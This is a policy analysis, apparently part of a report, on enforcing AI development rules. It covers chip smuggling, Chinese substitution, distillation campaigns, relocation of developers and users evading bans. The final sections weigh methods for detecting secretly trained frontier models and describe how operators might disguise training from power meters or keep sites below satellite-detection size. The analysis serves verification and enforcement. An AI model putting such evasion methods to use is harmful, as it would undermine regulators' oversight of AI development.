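These values can't be added up to give a total for smuggling, because some of the goods never reached China and most of the allegations remain unproven, although one defendant in Operation Gatekeeper has pleaded guilty. Diario TI points out that the intermediary in the Super Micro case bought $2.5 billion in servers, and that prosecutors gave $510 million as a separate figure for shipments to China. The House committee describes all $2.5 billion in servers as diverted, while Epoch assumed that between half and all of that amount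 eventually reached China.

Actual prices give a rough idea of how large a penalty must be to make smuggling unprofitable. One dealer sold an order for $103 million that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million, a gross gain of roughly $50 million. If the authorities detect a quarter of such deals, the penalty must exceed $200 million for the trade to lose money on average. CNAS says several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above that amount.

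But large penalties deter little if prosecutors can't prove the case or the defendant is a shell company with no assets. The House committee concluded that weak enforcement and limited penalties fail to deter smugglers, and blamed tight caps on civil fines, the difficulty of proving a crime and a lack of staff. According to CNAS, just three reported cases likely made about $140 million in profit, more than double the government's yearly budget for enforcing export controls. A licensed AI developer would be easier to punish, since it has offices, bank accounts and a legal business to lose.

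Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He said that the chips were diverted several sales down the supply chain and that Nvidia had broken no export law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed, but that both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

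The admission is credible because Huang has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, but it doesn't narrow the estimates. It also shows that a manufacturer can soon lose track of the chips it sells, so a regulator that wants to license training by computing power needs another way to find them.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

The case that export licences led to substitutes starts with market share. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the House committee that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more of the market. Chan says American restrictions shocked the Chinese government into making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain.

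Chinese companies' market share is a poor measure of substitution, because it rises when export controls cut Nvidia's sales, even if the Chinese companies make no more chips. For example, if they sell 10 chips and Nvidia's sales fall from 90 to 14, their share rises from 10% to 42%.

Output is more informative, and it seems to be growing fast. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon to make another 500,000 chips. These 2026 figures are plans, though, and the chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million that the United States will produce. Anthropic's earlier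 figure of 4% compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, and it is projected to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's.

Some of the Chinese output also relied on foreign parts, so Huawei's growth was partly another form of evasion. The House committee says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced nearly three million components for a Chinese design firm that secretly passed them to Huawei. Citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the committee adds that every known dismantling of a Huawei AI chip has revealed stockpiled foreign parts.

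China's push to build its own chip industry began before the export controls. China set out to lead every major part of the industry in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support for chips between 2014 and 2030. Anthropic uses this history to argue that the controls didn't cause China's drive for self-sufficiency. The history shows that China would have built a chip industry without the controls, but they may still have sped up the work.

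There is better evidence that Chinese factories changed what they bought after October 2022. At ASML, the Dutch market leader, China's share of sales of one important type of chipmaking machine rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese chipmakers could still buy these machines legally for most factories, and they had good reason to stock up before the rules changed again. Investment does seem to have accelerated, and this was possible because the controls were only partial.

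The main effect of the controls was probably to give Huawei customers. The state can pay for a factory, but it can't easily persuade a company like Alibaba to train models on inferior chips when better ones are available. Of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, CNAS found that only two used Chinese chips. Chan describes how AI companies had to help Chinese chipmakers improve their software once Nvidia's best products were illegal.

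This effect may be hard to reverse. When the US government allowed sales of the H20 again, the Chinese government restricted them, and a year later it was still reluctant to allow sales of the H200. Huawei now plans to have its next chip ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Chinese companies are less reluctant than their government to use the H200. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million of them in their data centres in Southeast Asia, but American officials returned the applications without a decision.

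### Copying the model instead of buying the chip

A developer that is short of chips can also rely more on distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of other developers' models. This gives it some of the benefit of computing power that somebody else paid for. American companies bar Chinese competitors from doing this with their models, so distillation is a second way to get a restricted capability.

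According to the House committee, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI said that most activity of this kind on its platform appeared to come from China. These accusations come from competitors, and Beijing disputes them.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. The House committee believes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without stolen capabilities and Western hardware. Anthropic says distillation gives near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. Chan agrees that the distillation campaigns are serious but thinks distillation improves a model only up to a point and can't fully explain China's progress. He points to Chinese laboratories' published research on efficiency,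 which American researchers recognise as original.

Sixteen million exchanges could have made a large or a modest difference. Only the Chinese developers could find out, by comparing a model with a version trained without the copied material. Chan's view seems more plausible than the committee's, since a company that only copied would have had little to publish. But both explanations can be true, and good researchers may also be better at using what they copy.

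Chip controls make distillation more attractive because they raise the cost of achieving the same result independently. They may also limit distillation. Anthropic argues that a developer still needs a minimum amount of computing power to use the copied outputs well. Requiring approval before American models are released would also delay some foreign competitors, because they can't easily distil a model that customers can't yet use. An American rule could therefore slow Chinese companies a little, even though it wouldn't bind them.

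### Leaky but costly, or counterproductive?

Defenders of the controls accept that some chips reach China despite them. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that the controls still impose "a large differential cost" on China, and that technology to verify a chip's location could make smuggling negligible. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said the controls should be judged against where the competition would stand without them. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's, and that perhaps a hundred times as many were made.

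The behaviour of Chinese companies supports this view. They pay smugglers up to twice the normal price, rent chips in other countries and apply for more than a million H200s. Companies with enough good chips at home would have little reason to do any of this.

ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, every tenth of China's rented computing power that the November rule actually blocks will delay China in reaching a given level of frontier computing power by a little over a month. Blocking half would cause a delay of five to six months. The effect on models would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers can copy and economise. The effect also depends on enforcement. The rule exempts chips used only for recommending content, such as the next video in an app, and officials may find it hard to check what a distant data centre is doing.

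Critics think the policy is self-defeating. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that it rests on an outdated belief in the importance of hardware, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek as proof that a company can do well without the most advanced chips, but reports that DeepSeek has since used banned Blackwell chips weaken that example. Better algorithms also don't fully replace chips. Sanders points out that advancing the frontier keeps taking more computing power, so controls can delay China there even as older abilities take less computing power to reach.

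Huang has also argued that the restrictions haven't slowed China, but his company sells the chips. Chan, who has no such stake, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

If Chan is right, whether export licences benefit the United States depends on when AI becomes decisive in its contest with China. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that forecast is correct, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to matter much. If progress takes decades, the United States may have gained a few years' advantage but ended up with a competitor it can no longer restrain.

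A self-sufficient China would also make a common rule harder to enforce. As long as Chinese developers depend on American chips, Washington has some leverage over them and some idea of how much computing power they have. Martijn Rasser, who defends the controls as a way to buy time, conceded to The Cipher Brief that a technologically independent China would pose a greater risk of surprise. He doesn't think Washington could have prevented that independence by selling more chips. If he's right, American leverage over Chinese AI will end whatever the export rules are, and any agreement that relies on that leverage would have to come before Chinese factories catch up.

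## Do developers move abroad, and do users get round the rules?

A developer that doesn't want to apply for a licence can move to a country that doesn't require one, instead of hiding its work. This is usually legal, but the rule then covers one fewer competitor.

How much a developer gains by moving abroad depends on what the rule covers. If a country requires a licence to train models on its soil, a developer can train elsewhere and still sell the finished model in that country. If the country requires a licence to release a model, moving achieves little, because the developer needs approval to sell there wherever it trained the model. It can avoid the licence only by giving up the market, and people there who still want the model then have to get round the block themselves.

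### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned late that month, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden ban as a natural experiment. Their best-known result, that the output of Italian programmers fell by half, comes from the first of two versions of their study and is easy to misread.

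*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy. The rest were a comparison group in Austria and France, which had no ban. The study measured how Italian users' activity changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the first Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in the other two countries.

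The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three working days. These users' total activity didn't change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

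About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days. Because that number is so small, the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first and doesn't repeat this result. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and counts most kinds of productive work. Overall output didn't change significantly. Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), though this result weakens after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with its mistakes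 or distracting them.

A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, which is still far less than half.

The evidence that people looked for ways round the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above this estimate on a 100-point scale. They averaged 21 points above it over the week. Traffic through hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by roughly 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. *Beyond Code* also reports a rise in VPN searches, which ended when the ban did.

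Some people who search for a VPN never use one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use. Evasion also makes the effect on output hard to interpret. A programmer who was back on ChatGPT within an hour would show almost no change, so the small effects could mean either that losing ChatGPT made little difference to output or that few programmers lost it for long. Many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices, so people probably evaded the ban more at home than at work.

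### Why a limit on training is harder to evade

Users can get round a national block more easily than developers can get round a ban on training. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, users there could still reach it through a VPN, which takes minutes to set up and costs a few euros a month. A developer barred from training a model at home has to move the training itself, which means finding thousands of chips abroad and the electricity to run them for months.

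The closest equivalent to using a VPN is renting chips in another country, as Chinese companies have done on a large scale. Regulators would find this much easier to control than every VPN provider, because the owner of a large cluster is a business with premises and an American chip supplier. The US government now requires licences for some of this trade.

Users can evade release approval more easily. If American officials refused to clear a foreign model, Americans could still reach it through a VPN, or download it if its weights were open, just as scientists in China got access to ChatGPT. Hospitals and banks would be much less likely to do this, so the developer would still lose business.

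### Products withheld from Europe

In the European Union, companies have mostly responded to rules by holding products back. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can force large platforms to open their systems to rivals. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after American ones. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It had been in dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts.

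The laws in these cases concerned privacy and competition, and none of the companies was waiting for an AI licence. The companies also had a reason to blame those laws, since disappointed customers put pressure on regulators. Each case was about market access, not where anyone trained a model. Meta kept its research laboratory in Paris while withholding its newest models from European companies. Its restriction was a clause in the terms of use for files anyone could download, so a hobbyist could ignore it, though a careful company would obey.

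OpenAI came closer to threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced an office in Dublin. Such a threat is easy to make, but carrying it out would have meant giving up a market of about 450 million people.

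### Manus moves to Singapore

The best-documented relocation of an AI company is Manus's. Manus is a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as building websites with little supervision. According to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, Manus raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July it closed its Chinese offices and laid off dozens of employees, then moved to Singapore without asking Beijing for approval. Zhang (2026) calls this an "identity reconstruction", in which Manus moved its headquarters, legal registration and core team. In December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

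Restrictions on investment and technology transfer helped to cause the move, not regulation of AI models. Reuters reports that incorporating in Singapore let the parent company avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, as well as Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Since January 2025, American investors have had to avoid certain Chinese AI deals or report them to the government, according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* adds that the move gave Manus access to American AI models and advanced chips. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups relocating* says Chinese founders usually choose Singapore for Western capital, American models and customers around the world. Neither tax nor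 China's approval system for chatbots is prominent in these accounts.

Beijing didn't accept that Manus had left. It began an investigation in January 2026, summoned the two founders in March and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April it ordered the parties to undo the sale, though Meta said the deal had complied with the law. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China blocked Meta’s $2-bn deal for Manus AI, and what this*, argued that the company's present address mattered less than its links to China through technology, staff and data. Lawyers and reporters wondered how China could enforce the order against a company in Singapore. But eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus had announced that it would operate independently again and delete some data going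 back to late December. Beijing's power over the founders probably helped it enforce the order.

The order may deter other companies from leaving China once they are established, but it also gives founders a reason to start abroad. The Straits Times concludes that founders now have to choose between staying in China and setting up abroad from the first day, before they have built anything that Beijing could claim. A strict licence that bars companies from moving abroad could have the same effect on start-ups in other countries.

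Manus's move is weaker evidence about whether frontier developers would move. Manus builds agents on other people's models and had no large training cluster to leave behind. A company like that can move with a few dozen engineers and their laptops.

### What happened to polluting industries

Economists have studied a similar question about factories for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*. They found that the rules have measurable short-run effects on trade and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. The table gives some of the review's estimates.

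| Stricter rules or higher costs | Associated change |
|---|---|
| American pollution-control costs rise by 1% | Net imports rise by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| The energy-price gap between two countries widens by 10% | Imports between them rise by 0.2% |
| A US state's relative pollution-control costs rise by 10% | Foreign investment in its manufacturing falls by 0.8%, and in chemicals by 2% |
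| US counties come under stricter air-quality rules | Multinationals based there increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9% |
| A county in New York State comes under stricter air-quality rules | Nearly 63% fewer relocating plants arrive |

The last effect is far larger than the others. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that regulation matters more between neighbouring counties because they differ less in other ways. By the same logic, a federal AI licence would be much harder to avoid than one that applied only to training in one American state, since a company could easily use a data centre in the next state.

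The low cost of complying helps to explain why most of the effects are small. In 2005 American paper, steel and oil-refining companies spent about 1% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules. Many of the dirtiest industries also have expensive plants that they can't move, and some benefit from being close to related businesses.

Two newer studies seem to disagree about the average effect. Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, compared 111 countries and found that environmental policy that was one standard deviation stricter was associated with 22.3% less foreign investment. The effect was weaker in rich countries and absent in the two-fifths of countries with the laxest policies. Investors seemed to respond to a country's laws rather than to how well it enforced them. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental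 regulation and FDI*, examined 79,696 manufacturing investments and found no significant overall effect. But when rich countries tightened their rules, polluting industries directed more of their investment to poorer countries.

Chiappini and Gerard used an index built from climate laws, treaties and emissions, and looked at the total value of foreign investment, while Carril-Caccia and colleagues used a survey of executives and counted projects. Their results for particular industries are probably a better guide to AI than either average, since a licence would apply to a few companies that have a lot to lose. A developer that had to wait three months to release its best model could lose far more than one per cent of a year's sales, which is less than four days' worth, so the small effects in the review are reassuring only if the licence is light.

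### What ties frontier developers to a place

A frontier developer would be hard to move, more like a steelmaker than like Manus. It needs large data centres, which may wait years for a grid connection. Its engineers have homes and families, and many could join a local rival instead of following their employer overseas. The many foreign-born staff at American laboratories may be more willing to move, but not necessarily to the same country. Customers are less of a reason to stay, because a company can serve them from abroad if the law allows it.

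Access to chips is the strongest reason for an American company to stay, because the US government already controls where the most advanced ones can be exported. If a developer moved to Singapore or Malaysia to avoid a licence for training, its suppliers would need an export licence to send it certain advanced chips. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the government might also treat sending a trained model abroad as an export. An American developer therefore has fewer places to move to than the full list of countries without AI licences, at least while it depends on American chips.

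Suppose a licence delayed a developer by three months a year, and moving abroad set it back 18 months. The developer would need six years to make up the time lost in the move, and few companies in this industry plan that far ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and a company could lose less time by building the new site while it kept working at the old one.

A gradual move is the more realistic danger, because AI companies replace and add equipment much faster than steelmakers do. If a company doubled its stock of chips every six months, as the laboratories in Gan's model do, and put every new chip abroad, it would have half its computing power there after six months and three-quarters after a year, without closing anything at home. It would still need sites, electricity and export licences for those chips, which would slow it down considerably. But companies choose sites long before they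 fill them, so if licensing were driving development abroad, the first sign would probably be developers planning their next data centres in other countries while keeping their headquarters where they were.

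## Could a frontier model be trained in secret?

A developer can openly build its next data centre in another country. Hiding the work altogether is harder, because training a frontier model means running a building full of chips at high power for weeks or months. The difficulty depends first on how big that building has to be.

### The size of a secret site

Two of the American bills apply from 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers usually train with, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. If N is the number of chips, the time in seconds is

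10^26 / (N × 0.4 × 10^15).

With 10,000 chips this comes to 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. Each chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site would draw about 13 megawatts throughout. With 100,000 chips the run would take 29 days and draw 130 megawatts. Either run would use about 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The larger site would give outsiders less time to notice the training, but it would have ten times as many chips and draw ten times as much power.

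Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, uses 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9 billion. That is about $450 million per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost at Omaha's rate | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | $4.5 million | 79 years | 790 years |
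| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | $45 million | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | $450 million | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | $4.5 billion | 29 days | 290 days |

The last column matters because frontier training runs keep getting larger. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, it triples during the 290 days that a 10,000-chip project needs to reach 10^26 operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest clusters already had more than 100,000 chips in early 2025. A hidden project with 10,000 chips could therefore break the law without getting near the frontier.

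But if a common rule stopped every other developer, the frontier would stop advancing, and even a slow secret project could pass it. A developer who broke the rule would therefore need a smaller site if the rule restrained others more effectively.

### Looking for undeclared sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined the detection methods in eight proposals for international AI agreements to estimate how small a site can be before each method misses it. They relied on other people's measurements and did no searching of their own. They judge that undeclared sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they put at 10 megawatts, and that detection gets much worse below that. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at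 the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Satellites are the main way to detect larger data centres, and they need no permission from the country below. A 10-megawatt data centre stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used only 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

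Smaller sites are also far more numerous. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could investigate a thousand buildings one at a time, but checking 30,000, plus all the other buildings that resemble them, would be much harder.

Satellites and electricity records reveal how much power a site uses, but the proposed laws measure computing in operations, and more efficient chips perform more operations with the same power. The Omaha site now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI's projection implies nearly 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028. If other sites improve as much, 10 megawatts will support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400. The amount of computing power that could escape notice would then grow almost threefold in two years, even if detection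 got no worse.

Researchers who use only public information still miss most of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covered 10–20% of it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many data centres smaller than 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it. This is a reason to treat satellite images as one tool among several, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends.

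### Counting chips instead of buildings

The alternative is to trace chips from the factory to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million have Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

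A million chips would fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each, or ten with 100,000 each. A 10,000-chip site needs about 0.05% of the world's frontier AI chips, so chip records would have to be accurate to within that margin to rule one out. No existing records are nearly that accurate, especially now that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. Records of who owns a chip also don't show where it is.

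New chips are much easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, just three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but they first need better protection against tampering.

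The main gap in a chip register started today would be the chips already in circulation. Those chips would matter less to a race as the frontier advanced, but a million of them would be more than enough to train a model above the threshold in the current bills.

### Watching a site that inspectors know about

A licensed developer could secretly train a model in a datacentre the regulator knows about, by claiming that the chips are serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether an electricity meter could reveal this.

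During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Power use is more irregular when the chips are serving customers. Kimpson and colleagues simulated both patterns and wrote a program that follows the training rhythm even as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the program recognised at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which inspectors could attach to the site's power supply without trusting the operator's equipment.

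Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one hid a large share of the five-minute readings from the program, up to 73% in its strongest form. But real training runs last for weeks, so inspectors get many chances to detect them. When the program monitored 200 of these disguised runs for a simulated day, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end. It wrongly flagged about one honest site in a thousand.

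The program missed the other 13%, and more time would hardly have helped. In 25 of those 26 runs, its evidence wasn't growing, so it would probably never have raised an alarm. An inspector would need another source of information to catch them.

In a small experiment, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers had tuned both versions. In the 10,000-chip example, 93% more computation would lengthen the run from 290 days to about 560. Kimpson and colleagues also cite measurements on a single real chip, in which four other disguises reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%.

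All the detection rates come from simulated data, because companies with real power readings from large sites keep them private. The simulation of customer traffic is the weakest part, since nobody has compared it with actual readings. The researchers measured the 93% on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and the figure could be quite different for a frontier model. They also didn't test some possible disguises. Other work with a regular rhythm can set off the alarm too, so an alarm would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a violation.

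The meter would also miss a licensed company's engineers using a finished model early. This involves the same kind of computing as serving customers, so the power readings would look much the same. To catch it, inspectors would have to see which model is running and who is using it.

### How several imperfect checks add up

No single method comes close to certainty, so most proposals combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

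1. security features inside the chips, which record what they have been doing;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

The last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get round the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, even without speculative new technology, though they would have to build and install special hardware.

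Suppose that chip records have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, intelligence agencies 40% and insiders 50%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%.

These percentages are made up, but the calculation shows why a cheat has the harder task. In ordinary computer security the defender loses after one mistake. Here, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out, the cheat loses after being caught once. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.)

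The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A government that controls the police, the power company and the customs service could weaken several of them together, which would put the true figure below 79%. The three layers that are ready now also share a weakness, because they all depend partly on people talking.

### Restricting research as well as training

A secret project also needs ideas, and developing them takes far less equipment than the final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want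 to advance the frontier eventually need a larger site, which is easier to find.

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on certain research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that inspectors already know about, five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop knowledge and models from spreading. For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI model that reads a company's code and reports only possible violations. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. Some other methods, such as lie detectors, are much less reliable.

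Whistleblowers are a promising way to expose secret training, partly because frontier AI takes a lot of people. If each of 200 people who know about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A reward would make people more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the minimum fine for a year's violation would be $365 million, so the same share would be $37 million to $110 million.

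This protection may not last, because AI already does a growing share of AI research. Scher warns that once AI can do all of it, a covert project will need chips but hardly any people. Whistleblowers would then become less useful, and a secret project would become more valuable at the same time. This is partly why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research.

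Governments haven't built most of the tools needed to monitor and verify AI computing. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without their cooperation. It also proposed a consortium of government and industry to test verification equipment and build one fully verifiable data centre.

### What secrecy costs the project

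Secrecy makes recruiting harder, even for a project that nobody discovers. The project can't advertise for staff, and the people it wants have good legal alternatives. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the tens of thousands, so a few dozen well-known ones might attract attention if they stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation. Those who joined couldn't talk about their work or put it on a CV.

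Money is just as much of a problem. At Omaha's rate, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $4.5 billion, and the developer couldn't earn anything by offering the finished model to the public. Private investors would have to risk that sum on a crime, and a listed company would have to hide the spending from its auditors. A data centre owner could avoid the expense by misusing its own chips, but it would lose the income from renting them out.

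Scher guesses that if an international agreement made frontier research a crime, the total effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This informal estimate depends heavily on whether people believe the law will be enforced. It also applies to a ban, whereas licensing would let legal research continue on a large scale. A secret project would then face more competition for staff and have to keep up with an advancing frontier, but the money and skills it needed would also be more plentiful.

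### When hiding would pay

Hiding a training run is worthwhile if the gain, G, is larger than p × L, the chance of detection times the loss from being caught. The costs of secrecy reduce G. Detection counts towards p only if it comes soon enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early warning as detection before the cheat has gained a meaningful advantage. Inspectors who find a site a month into training will catch it a tenth of the way through if it has 10,000 chips, but a day after training ends if it has 100,000.

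Suppose a secret model would be worth an extra $10 billion to an American developer, and losing its licence would cost it $50 billion. Hiding the model is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 20%. At the 79% chance of detection from the earlier example, the expected loss is almost $40 billion, so a rational company would apply for the licence. But this assumes the government would really shut down one of the country's leading developers. If the company thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of that, the expected loss drops to about $8 billion and hiding becomes profitable. Even if detection were certain, the company would expect to break even. Making the penalty credible may therefore deter companies more than better sensors would.

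Companies are still the easiest of the three to deter, since they have a legal business to lose. A company like OpenAI or Google seems unlikely to build a completely hidden site. Misreporting what happens at a known site is more plausible, and meters and resident inspectors would help most against that.

An American licence doesn't bind other governments, so a state training a model in secret is a problem only under an international agreement, or if a government secretly exempts its own military from a domestic law. Governments would be the hardest to catch. They can keep inspectors out and pay for a site that never earns anything, and several have run secret weapons programmes. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, one participant argued that both governments could probably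 run covert projects with more chips and knowledge than anybody else.

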